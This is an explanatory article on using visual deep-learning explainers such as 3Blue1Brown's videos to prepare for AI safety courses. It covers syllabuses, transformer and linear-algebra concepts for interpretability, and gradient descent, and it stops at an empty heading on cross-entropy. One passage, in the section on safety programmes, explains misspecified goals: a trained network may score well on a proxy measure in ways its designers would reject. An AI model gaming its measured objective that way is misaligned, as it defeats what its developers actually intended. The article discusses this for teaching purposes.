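# Visual and interactive explanations of deep learning as preparation for AI safety study

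## The explainers and their place before safety courses

Visual and interactive explanations of deep learning are videos, web articles, browser tools and programming courses that teach how neural networks work, mostly through pictures and exercises, with little formal mathematics. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers write a procedure, called training, that automatically adjusts these numbers until the program does well on examples. Deep learning uses networks with many successive stages, called layers, and underlies current chatbots and image generators.

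AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. People come to it from mathematics, software, policy and other fields, and many of them first learn about neural networks from visual and interactive explainers. Some organisers of safety courses assign these explainers, and others expect applicants to know roughly the same material already.

### Four kinds of material

The best known of the explainers is a series of animated videos by 3Blue1Brown, primarily a YouTube channel about mathematics, run by Grant Sanderson. Sanderson writes in *About* that the videos and Manim, the software that animates them, began as side projects near the end of studying mathematics and computer science at Stanford. The channel's website has written versions of many lessons.

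Grant Sanderson began the *Neural Networks* series on his channel 3Blue1Brown on 5 October 2017 with *But what is a Neural Network?* Within a month he had added *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, *What is backpropagation really doing?* and *Backpropagation calculus*. Their running example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. More than six years later, he turned to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He released *But what is a GPT?*, now retitled *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, on 1 April 2024 and a lesson on attention six days later. He added *How might LLMs store facts* in August and the short *Large Language Models explained briefly* in November.

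In 2026 Sanderson added two lessons on information theory, *Reinventing Entropy* on 7 June and *But what is Cross-Entropy?* on 16 July. He had originally planned a single video on cross-entropy, the quantity that language models are trained to reduce. Computing it takes one line of code, as he remarked in the newsletter for *Reinventing Entropy*, but he expanded the plan to a series of three to explain why it is the right quantity.

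Titles identify the lessons more reliably than chapter numbers do. On the website, the page *Analyzing our neural network* is chapter 3, which makes *Backpropagation calculus* chapter 5 there, but the title of the first transformer lesson also contains "Chapter 5".

Interactive articles have figures that the reader can manipulate. In machine learning, their main venue was the online journal Distill, which Chris Olah, Shan Carter and others launched in 2017 and which stopped publishing in 2021. Distill published original research as well as tutorials. Its Circuits thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of an image-recognition network, is an early example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) began to study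 language models in a similar way and cited the Circuits thread as its precedent.

A visualizer is a web page that shows a network's internal computations step by step. Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization* (2023) is a 3D walkthrough of a small transformer. *Transformer Explainer*, which a group at Georgia Tech released in 2024, runs a small language model in the browser on any sentence the user types.

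In a code-along course, the learner writes the code for the network. In a two-and-a-half-hour video lesson from 2022, Andrej Karpathy builds micrograd, a miniature training library, from an empty file. ARENA, a programme that teaches deep learning for technical safety work, published its exercises online because it had far more applicants than places.

### What safety programmes ask of them

People who want to follow and judge arguments about AI risk need a very different amount of preparation from people who want to do interpretability research, and the published syllabuses differ accordingly.

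MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group that teaches participants to follow arguments on subjects such as misspecified goals, deceptive behaviour, oversight and regulation. An optional, self-paced unit, *Week 0*, comes first. Its learning objectives are to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer. MAIA calls a solid understanding of the 3Blue1Brown playlist "fully sufficient" for these objectives and assigns chapters 1 to 6, about two hours of video. Everything else on the list is optional, including Karpathy's lesson, which is longer than the whole assignment. If MAIA is using the chapter numbers in the YouTube titles, the assignment ends with the lesson on attention and omits the next one, *How might LLMs store facts*, which covers the other main component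 of a transformer.

Two hours of preparation is defensible for most of that reading group. The argument about misspecified goals, for example, is that training adjusts a network to do well on a measured number that only stands in for what the designers want, so the network may come to do well on the number in a way they would reject. A reader can weigh this knowing only that training works on a measured number and that nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. MAIA's week on interpretability calls for more background. One of its subjects is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal values. A probe makes little sense to anyone who hasn't learned to treat those values as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that also describes a point or direction in space.

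BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses and has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, sets a similar threshold. Applicants to its 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, should understand the basics of how developers train and fine-tune large language models. They should also know that data, algorithms and computing power drive progress in AI, and that gradient descent optimises a network's "reward function". That last phrase is imprecise, because gradient descent changes a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Some later stages of training instead try to increase a score called a reward, but they too change the weights, not the reward function. The error matters a little in a safety course, where much of the argument concerns the difference between the score that designers set and what the network learns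 to do.

Applicants who lack this background can take AI Foundations, a two-hour course that BlueDot Impact designed for people with no technical training beyond high-school mathematics. Its stated purpose is to teach them enough to evaluate how robust safety techniques are, an ambitious goal for such a short course.

The 2017 lessons seem to have become less central to BlueDot's governance teaching. The main resources in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* for the 2023 governance course included both *But what is a Neural Network?* and *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*. In a later governance unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* on how AI systems work, both are optional, and the main list has *Large Language Models explained briefly* instead. It also includes Jones (2024), *How Does AI Learn?*, a beginner's text by a BlueDot author that starts with an estate agent fitting a straight line to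 house prices. The change is probably sensible for readers headed for policy, because a short film on text prediction is closer to the systems that policy is about, even though the digit network shows more of how a network works.

Preparation for interpretability research is quite different. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* with Jess Smith. They also recommend 3Blue1Brown, but for linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and they offer the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right* as an alternative. They want the reader to grasp "deeply & intuitively" what a basis is, how to change it, and why a matrix is a map from one vector space to another. Probability, the chain rule of calculus and Python come next. For neural networks they recommend Karpathy's video, and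 for transformers an exercise in which the learner completes a template to build a working copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with automatic tests for each part. They think anyone who can do this without copying basically understands the architecture. The guide now opens with a link to a newer one by Nanda as a better starting point, but its advice to start writing code early still holds.

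So both kinds of syllabus use the same channel, but it is the whole technical preparation for MAIA, whereas Nanda and Smith use it for one item in a list that ends in working code. BlueDot divides its courses in about the same way. Its conceptual courses need no programming, while participants in its *Technical AI Safety Project* should already be comfortable coding.

### A first network: handwritten digits

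The example network in 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* takes a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the largest number is the network's answer. Between the input and output are two "hidden" layers of 16 neurons each. Sanderson admits that this choice is fairly arbitrary, and that he picked 16 because it fit on the screen.

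Sanderson asks the viewer to think of a neuron at first as "a thing that holds a number", and later corrects this to a function, which is the more useful idea. A neuron takes all the numbers in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, adds one further number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, with pixel brightnesses a₁ to a₇₈₄:

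activation = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₇₈₄a₇₈₄ + b)

The result is the neuron's activation, its value for this particular picture. σ stands for the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Activations change with every input, while the weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, stay fixed once training is over.

Suppose we set a neuron's weights by hand, making them positive on a short horizontal strip of pixels, negative on the pixels just above and below, and zero everywhere else. The weighted sum is largest when the strip is bright and its surroundings are dark, so the neuron responds to a short horizontal edge in that spot. A bias of −10 would keep it inactive until the weighted sum passed 10. Sanderson hopes that the network might use layers of such detectors, first for edges and then for loops and lines, but the trained network does not match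 this description.

The connections between neurons determine the parameter count. Every neuron has one weight for each number in the previous layer, plus one bias. The 784 inputs are pixel values, so they have no parameters.

| Connection | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 pixels to 16 neurons | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 | 12,560 |
| 16 neurons to 16 neurons | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 272 |
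| 16 neurons to 10 outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Whole network | 12,960 | 42 | 13,002 |

Nearly 97 per cent of the parameters are in the first step because a picture has many pixels. The estate agent's straight line has only two parameters, a slope and a starting height.

Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The sigmoid has largely been replaced in this role. It is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs, where small changes to the weights have hardly any effect, and this makes training slow. Lisha Li, a guest in the original video, explains that practitioners moved to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A learner who starts with this lesson should therefore not assume that activations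 always lie between 0 and 1.

### From digits to text: the transformer

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which is old but has well-known dimensions. The text is first split into tokens, so that "cleverest", for instance, becomes "cle", "ve" and "rest". GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each as a vector of 12,288 numbers, called its embedding. The table of embeddings alone holds 617,558,016 weights, about 47,000 times as many as the entire digit network but a small part of the model's 175 billion.

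These vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention block uses several attention heads in parallel to move information between token positions, so the vector for "model" can become different in "fashion model" and "machine learning model". An MLP block processes each position separately, using two matrices with a non-linear function between them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block.

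The wiring differs from that of the digit network in one important respect. There, each layer's activations replace those of the layer before. In a transformer, a block computes something from the current vector at a position and adds the result to that vector:

x ← x + output of the attention block  
x ← x + output of the MLP block

Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far, with 192 additions by the end in GPT-3. What a block adds stays available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according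 to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the computation again.

Sanderson and Sun describe the same process but call the vector an "embedding" throughout. They picture it being tugged in different directions, so that a vector that began as "king" ends up pointing towards a murderous king of Scotland in Shakespearean language. Each tug is an addition, so the arithmetic is the same. Elhage and colleagues prefer their own term because they believe that the vector at one position often also carries information about other tokens, which is easy to miss when the vector is treated as the meaning of a single word.

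Their picture also shows why researchers need more mathematics than readers of risk arguments do. Because blocks communicate only by adding to the stream and reading from it, a researcher can multiply one layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix to measure how strongly the later layer picks up the earlier one's output. A researcher could also rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing what the model does. The 12,288 numbers in the vector therefore need not mean anything individually, and researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead, which is why Nanda and Smith insist on bases and changes of basis.

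## Linear algebra and calculus taught through pictures

Grant Sanderson teaches much of this mathematics in two older series, *Essence of Linear Algebra* and *Essence of Calculus*. The index page for the first, 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra*, lists sixteen lessons, fourteen from August and September 2016, before the transformer existed, and two added in 2019 and 2021. The calculus series followed in spring 2017, and its second lesson is 3Blue1Brown's *The paradox of the derivative* (2017). Both series rely on pictures in one, two or three dimensions.

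Some of the lessons correspond closely to skills that interpretability papers take for granted:

| Lesson | Main idea | Use in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| *Linear transformations and matrices* | A matrix moves every point of a space | Following what a block does to a vector |
| *Matrix multiplication as composition* | A product of matrices performs one movement after another | Measuring how strongly a later layer picks up an earlier layer's output |
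| *Nonsquare matrices as transformations between dimensions* | Input and output can differ in dimension | Attention heads, which work with short vectors |
| *Dot products and duality* | One number relates to how well two vectors align | Neurons, linear probes, comparing directions |
| *Change of basis* | One vector has different coordinates on different grids | Features that do not match single neurons |
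| *Eigenvectors and eigenvalues* | Some vectors keep their direction and change only in length | Detecting attention heads that copy tokens |
| *The other way to visualize derivatives* | A derivative measures sensitivity to small changes | Estimating which activations affect an output |

### Matrices and dot products

Sanderson (2016), in *Linear transformations and matrices*, treats a matrix as a movement of space that keeps grid lines parallel and evenly spaced and leaves the origin in place. Under these conditions, the landing places of the two basis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), determine where every other vector goes. If (1, 0) lands on (1, −2) and (0, 1) lands on (3, 0), then (−1, 2) must land on

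−1 × (1, −2) + 2 × (3, 0) = (5, 2)

The columns of a two-by-two matrix show where the two basis vectors land when the matrix transforms the plane. The moving grid gets messy even in three dimensions, so 3Blue1Brown's *3d transformations* recommends following only the basis vectors. Nobody can draw the grid for a GPT-3 vector of 12,288 numbers, but each column of a matrix still shows where one basis vector lands.

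The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. Geometrically, it is the signed length of one vector's projection onto the other, multiplied by the other's length. It is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. The weighted sum inside a neuron is a dot product between the neuron's inputs and its weights, so the weights define a direction and the sum measures how far the input extends along it. 3Blue1Brown's *Dot products and duality* shows that every linear map from vectors to single numbers is a dot product with some fixed vector. A linear probe is therefore also a direction, fitted to data.

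The dot product alone is a poor measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, because it also grows with their lengths. The vector (1, 1) has a dot product of 10 with (10, 0) but only 2 with itself. Researchers often divide by both lengths to get the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 0.71 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### One activation in two bases

In 3Blue1Brown's *Change of basis*, an imaginary friend called Jennifer uses different basis vectors from ours. With the numbers in napsterinblue's *Change of Basis*, a set of notes on the lesson, hers are (2, 1) and (−1, 1) on our grid. When she writes (−1, 2), she means

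−1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (−4, 1)

Neither grid is more correct than the other, or in the lesson's words, "Space itself has no intrinsic grid."

The same idea explains why a feature, a property of the input that a network represents, need not be a neuron. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, have the values 3 and 1 for some input. In the neuron basis the activation is (3, 1). Now take two other perpendicular directions of length one, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The coordinates along them are the dot products:

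(3, 1) · (1, 1)/√2 = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83  
(3, 1) · (1, −1)/√2 = 2/√2 ≈ 1.41

Multiplying each direction by its coordinate and adding the results gives (3, 1) again, so no information has disappeared.

Suppose this network represents "the text is in French" along the first direction and "the text is a question" along the second. The activation (3, 3) then means strongly French (4.24) and not a question (0), while (3, 0) means moderately French and equally a question (2.12 each). Neuron A has the value 3 in both cases. The inputs that activate it would be a mixture of French text and questions, so it would be called a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Along the two rotated directions, each coordinate has a single meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark that it would be convenient if individual neurons corresponded to clear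 features such as the colour red, but a network can work well without this.

Researchers cannot tell from the arithmetic which basis is meaningful, because both describe the activation completely. They need to examine which inputs produce large values along a direction and what later layers do with those values.

Dot products gave the new coordinates only because the new basis was orthonormal, meaning its vectors were perpendicular and had length one. Nanda and Smith list the difference between orthonormal and other bases as a useful extra. Jennifer's basis is not orthonormal. The dot product of (−4, 1) with her first basis vector is −7, but her first coordinate is −1. Translating into her system requires multiplying the vector by the inverse of the matrix whose columns are her basis vectors.

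The matrix for a transformation also depends on the basis. In our coordinates, the matrix for a quarter turn anticlockwise has columns (0, 1) and (−1, 0). To find Jennifer's matrix for the same turn, Sanderson translates her vector into our coordinates, rotates it, and translates the result back. Her matrix has columns (1/3, 5/3) and (−2/3, −1/3), which hardly look like a rotation. What a weight matrix does can be just as hard to recognise in an unsuitable basis.

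### The bases that non-linear functions make special

Parts of a neural network have an intrinsic grid, even if space does not. For example, a ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into 0, changes the values (2, −2) to (2, 0) in the neuron basis. In the rotated basis, the original vector has coordinates (0, 2.83), which a ReLU would leave unchanged. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the network's computation depends on the neuron basis, and training may therefore tend to align features with it. Researchers call this kind of basis a privileged basis. The linear algebra series does not cover this because it deals only with linear maps.

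In their 2021 framework for transformers, Elhage and colleagues classify a model's vectors by whether they have a privileged basis. The activations inside an MLP block do, so it makes some sense to look for meaning in a single coordinate. The residual stream does not, because rotating it together with the matrices that read from and write to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

In practice, the residual stream does have unusual coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took values beyond ±6. If the features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would spread thinly over all the coordinates, and no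 coordinate would stand out.

The three researchers first replaced the model's normalisation step, which rescales vectors, with one that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. They then rotated the residual stream of this trained model and adjusted all the matrices to match. Its loss barely changed from about 3.02, so the trained model did not need its special coordinates. Finally, they trained new models with random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned equally well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream.

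They mainly suspect Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately, but they do not consider the question settled. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to show how Adam differs from plain stochastic gradient descent. If someone rotates a network's parameter space, trains the network and then undoes the rotation, stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. A large value in one coordinate may therefore be a by-product of the training algorithm rather than a sign that the coordinate means something.

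### Low-rank matrices and singular values

The linear algebra series has no lesson on singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to take a matrix apart, and it treats low-rank matrices only lightly. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs fill. Sanderson does show the simplest case, in which both columns lie on one line and the matrix flattens the whole plane onto it. The matrix with columns (2, 1) and (4, 2) is an example. It sends (x, y) to

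(x + 2y) × (2, 1)

This is the same as taking the dot product of the input with (1, 2) and multiplying (2, 1) by the result. An input perpendicular to (1, 2), such as (2, −1), gives zero, so no later step can recover the input from the output.

Attention heads also compress vectors, on a larger scale. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical head reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 64 before writing back to the residual stream. The combined matrix, W_OV, has 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64, so the head discards at least 704 of the 768 dimensions it could copy from a token. An interpretability course from the Bau Lab tells students to "remember" that this matrix is low-rank, but someone who has watched only the 3Blue1Brown series may have learned little about this.

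SVD writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces like the one above. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a non-negative number called a singular value, and places the result along an output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The example matrix has one piece, with input direction (1, 2)/√5, output direction (2, 1)/√5 and singular value 5. *Singular Value Decomposition as Simply as Possible* (Gundersen, 2018) gives the geometric version, in which every linear transformation is a stretch, compression or reflection with a rotation before and after. The explanation is close to Sanderson's style and fills the gap well.

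For interpretability, *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* is more directly useful. It compares the pieces that SVD splits a matrix into with neurons that lack the non-linear function, and explains that keeping only the pieces with the largest singular values gives the best approximation of a chosen rank. A researcher can then study a few important directions instead of hundreds of thousands of matrix entries. Ahmad (2025) found in *Beyond Components* that known parts of transformer circuits act strongly along particular singular directions, although some of these remain hard to interpret. One likely reason is that SVD always produces perpendicular directions, and a network's features need not be perpendicular.

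The series covers eigenvectors, which a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, but they are no substitute for singular vectors. They require a square matrix, and as Strang (2020) points out in *Singular Values and Singular Vectors*, the data matrices of machine learning are not square. They also serve a different purpose, which is to show whether a direction comes out as it went in. This makes them suitable for detecting copying. Elhage and colleagues looked for attention heads that make a token more likely to appear again, which should produce positive eigenvalues, and judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying significantly. The full token-to-token matrix for each head has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is so low that they could get the non-zero eigenvalues from a 64-by-64 matrix.

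"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats positive eigenvalues as good evidence, but not proof, that an attention head copies tokens. The matrix with columns (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet it sends (1, 0) to (−1, −3). A head with this matrix would make the first token less likely to repeat. Such cases arise because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

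### Where low-dimensional pictures mislead

Neither series teaches probability, although Nanda and Smith expect learners to know about expected values, standard deviations and normal distributions. Learners need these even for the geometry, because random directions behave very differently in high dimensions.

Given two random vectors of length one in n dimensions, we can turn the axes so that the first vector points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/n. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this argument for text embeddings with 384 dimensions.

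| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance that the angle is within 10° of a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 17% |
| 384 | 0.051 | over 99.9% |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | practically 100% |

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) pictures a vector pointing to the north pole of a high-dimensional sphere, where nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. In a solid three-dimensional ball, about 3 per cent of the volume lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius, but in 384 dimensions about 98 per cent does.

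Two arrows with a cosine of 0.2 between them look almost unrelated in a flat drawing, but in 12,288 dimensions that cosine is about 22 standard deviations from the average for random directions. High-dimensional spaces can also hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions, which matters for how networks might store facts.

But the 1/√n rule is easy to misapply. It describes a single random pair of vectors, while researchers often search for the closest match among thousands. Among 50,000 random vectors in 384 dimensions, the best match to a given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.2 by chance. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how such extreme angles behave. Processing the data can also change the angle expected by chance. Subtracting the average of three vectors from each of them leaves three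 vectors that sum to zero. If these have similar lengths, the angles between them are near 120° rather than 90°.

Real embeddings are not random either. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in large models occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. Vectors confined to 100 dimensions have cosines of around 0.1 by chance, however many numbers each vector contains.

### Derivatives as sensitivity

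Most first courses in calculus present the derivative as the slope of a graph. Sanderson (2018), in *The other way to visualize derivatives*, instead presents it as the sensitivity of a function to "tiny nudges" of its input. He draws the inputs on one number line and the outputs on another. The function x² spreads points near 1 to about twice their original spacing and points near 3 to about six times, so the derivatives there are 2 and 6. Near −2 it stretches the line fourfold and flips it, so the derivative there is −4.

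This view suits neural networks because nobody can graph a loss that depends on thousands of weights, but one can still ask how a nudge to each weight changes the loss. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities, one for each weight. 3Blue1Brown's *Calculus* has no lesson devoted to the gradient, although its lesson on implicit differentiation considers functions with several inputs. The series does have a lesson on the chain rule, which training uses to calculate the gradient.

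Interpretability researchers also use derivatives to estimate which activations matter to an output, but a derivative only measures the effect of a tiny change. A sigmoid with an input of 10 has an output of 0.99995 and a derivative of about 0.00005, so a small nudge has almost no effect. Yet setting the input to 0 would cut the output to 0.5. Elhage and colleagues describe the same problem in attention heads. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient is small, and a method that relies on gradients can miss the information that made the head attend to that token.

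### Whether the geometric approach suits machine learning students

Instructors disagree about how much of this a student of deep learning needs. The teacher alfcnz (2024) begins each semester with visual resources to train students' "mental picture muscle", and calls *Essence of Linear Algebra* "a requirement". For more depth, alfcnz suggests Gilbert Strang's *Introduction to Linear Algebra* and Gundersen's article on SVD. Students with rusty mathematics should read the vector calculus chapter of *Mathematics for Machine Learning* before the first homework. The chapter would also supply the missing material on gradients. On *The Derivative*, a lecture page at UC San Diego, Bowers tells students with time for only one video to choose 3Blue1Brown's over his own "every time".

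One undergraduate deep learning syllabus gives the geometric approach to linear algebra a minor role. Its author thinks this approach works well in a linear algebra course but is less relevant to deep learning, where students mostly store and manipulate arrays of numbers. The main readings are two BetterExplained articles, including *A Programmer's Intuition for Matrix Multiplication*, and a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* with code for most concepts. The syllabus also suggests the first four 3Blue1Brown lessons, and perhaps the one on nonsquare matrices, as optional extras.

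The disagreement is largely about what the students will do next. Students who will build and train networks need to track array shapes and multiply arrays correctly, and code examples are better practice for that than animations. Students who will read interpretability papers need dot products, change of basis and eigenvectors, all of which come after the first four lessons.

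## How training is explained: gradient descent, backpropagation and cross-entropy

Training uses the derivatives of the loss to decide how to change a network's weights. In 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, Sanderson starts the digit network with random weights and biases, so its first outputs are useless. He then defines the loss, which he calls the "cost function". For one image, it is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and the ten desired values, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If every output were 0.5, the loss would be 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The network's overall loss is the average over tens of thousands of images.

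The images stay the same during training while the weights and biases change, so the loss is a function of those 13,002 numbers. Sanderson first draws such a function for a single weight, as a curve, and then for two weights, as a hilly surface whose height is the loss. Training resembles a ball rolling downhill. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, so each step subtracts a small multiple of it:

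new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The constant η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

Sanderson also describes the negative gradient as a list of 13,002 nudges, in which the sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower a weight. This is a better description to remember than the rolling ball, because it is what the program computes. A ball also builds up speed as it rolls, which plain gradient descent does not do.

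Sanderson interprets the size of each gradient entry as the relative importance of that weight, but the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. At a minimum of the loss, every entry is zero, although deleting some of the weights could still ruin the network. The training algorithm may also change the relative sizes of the updates. Adam rescales each weight's update, so its first step moves all the weights by about the same distance, even if one gradient entry is 32 times as large as another.

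### Backpropagation and the chain rule

Take a network with one input, one weight and no bias or non-linear function. The input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the target is 2. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. The chain rule splits the effect of the weight on the loss into two parts:

effect of the output on the loss: 2 × (1 − 2) = −2  
effect of the weight on the output: 2  
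gradient: −2 × 2 = −4

The negative sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.04.

Other learning rates give quite different results from the same gradient:

| Learning rate | New weight | New loss | Effect of further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.85 | Slow approach to the best weight, 1 |
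| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | Fast approach |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | Endless jumping between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.96 | Movement further away each time |

Suppose the input of 2 came from an earlier neuron, which multiplied its own input of 4 by a weight of 0.5. The effect of this neuron's output on the loss is −2 × 0.5 = −1, and the gradient for its weight is −1 × 4 = −4. The calculation reuses the −2 from the later layer. Backpropagation repeats this process from the loss back to the first layer, computing the whole gradient in one backward pass. Nudging each weight separately to measure its effect on the loss would require running the digit network about 13,000 times.

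Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, give the general formula for a weight in the last layer. It has one more factor, for the non-linear function:

gradient = previous activation × σ′(weighted sum) × 2(output − target)

When a neuron feeds several neurons in the next layer, its effect on the loss is the sum of its effects along all those paths. Otherwise, a larger network changes little except the number of indices.

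3Blue1Brown's *What is backpropagation really doing?* covers the same process without formulas. Given an image of a 2, training should make the output neuron for 2 more active. It can raise the neuron's bias, raise its weights from active neurons, or change the activations in the previous layer. Training cannot set those activations directly, so it works backward to the earlier weights and biases that produce them. It then averages the desired changes over all the images, because training on a single 2 would push the network to classify every image as a 2.

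In practice, a program averages the gradient over a small random batch at each step, say 100 images. Each step's direction is less accurate, but with 60,000 training images the network gets 600 updates in the time one exact step would take. Sanderson compares this to a drunk man stumbling quickly down a hill.

### How far the landscape picture holds

Sanderson correctly warns that the ball could end up in a valley that isn't the lowest, but a surface over two weights makes this look like a bigger problem than it usually is for large networks. At a local minimum, the surface must curve up in every direction. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but the surface curves up in some directions and down in others, like a mountain pass. If each of 13,002 directions curved up or down at random, the chance that all of them curved up would be about 1 in 10³⁹¹⁴. Sharda quotes a short version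 of this argument from a Welch Labs video, that gradient descent would have to get stuck "in every dimension at once".

The dimensions of a loss landscape are the model's weights, which are easy to confuse with the numbers in an activation vector. Sharda uses vectors of 1,536 numbers as an illustration, but a loss landscape has one dimension per parameter, or 175 billion for GPT-3.

In a real network, the curvatures in different directions depend on one another, and more of them are upward as the loss falls. The mathematics magazine Plus credits the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues with proving that saddle points are more likely than local minima in high dimensions. Such proofs rely on simplified models, so for real networks the result is a well-supported expectation rather than a proven fact.

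Saddle points can still slow training. On the surface x² − y², gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2 at each step. Starting from (1, 0.001), the height falls from 1 to about 0.001 in 15 steps and seems to have levelled off. By step 40 it has dropped to about −2.2. A flat stretch in a training curve is therefore weak evidence that training has reached a minimum.

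Valleys are also less separate than they look in the drawing. For example, a network with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained to give 1 when both inputs are 1. If the two inputs are equal in every training example, any weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero, so the minima form a line. Garipov and colleagues found something similar in image-recognition networks in 2018. They trained pairs of networks separately and connected their weights by paths with a single bend. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along these paths, while straight lines between the same networks crossed regions of high loss.

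Many other valleys are copies of one another, because reordering the 16 neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. The digit network has two such layers, so a minimum can have (16!)² copies, or about 4 × 10²⁶.

3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* gives too little evidence for Sanderson's conclusion that the trained network found "a happy little local minimum". The network classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly, but its first hidden layer has not learned the hoped-for edge detectors, and it confidently labels random noise as a 5. Neither of these failures shows that it is at a local minimum. It may be, especially as small networks get stuck more easily than large ones, but he would need to check that the gradient is near zero and that the surface curves upwards. Even the lowest point of this loss might have equally untidy weights,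 because the loss only measures the ten outputs.

The chain rule suggests a simpler explanation for part of the behaviour. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so the previous activation in the formula is zero, and so is the gradient for their weights. These weights keep their random starting values. In a noise image the corner pixels are not all black, so the untrained weights affect the output.

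The network's lack of uncertainty is due more to its training data than to its cost function, which Sanderson also blames for never giving it an "incentive" to be uncertain. If half the copies of an ambiguous image were labelled 4 and half were labelled 9, squared error would be lowest with an output of 0.5 for each digit, but the training data had no such examples.

The original video ends with an interview that the written lesson omits. In the transcript on Curatube's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, Sanderson and Lisha Li discuss an experiment in which researchers shuffled all the labels before training an image network. The network reached the same accuracy on the training images as with correct labels by memorising them, but its accuracy on new images could be no better than chance. Li adds that a later paper found that training accuracy improved slowly on random labels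 but quickly on real ones. She also mentions a theoretical result, based on many simplifications, that the local minima that networks tend to reach are of equal quality, meaning that they have a similar loss. The shuffled-label experiment shows that networks with the same training loss can have learned very different things.

### Cross-entropy and compression

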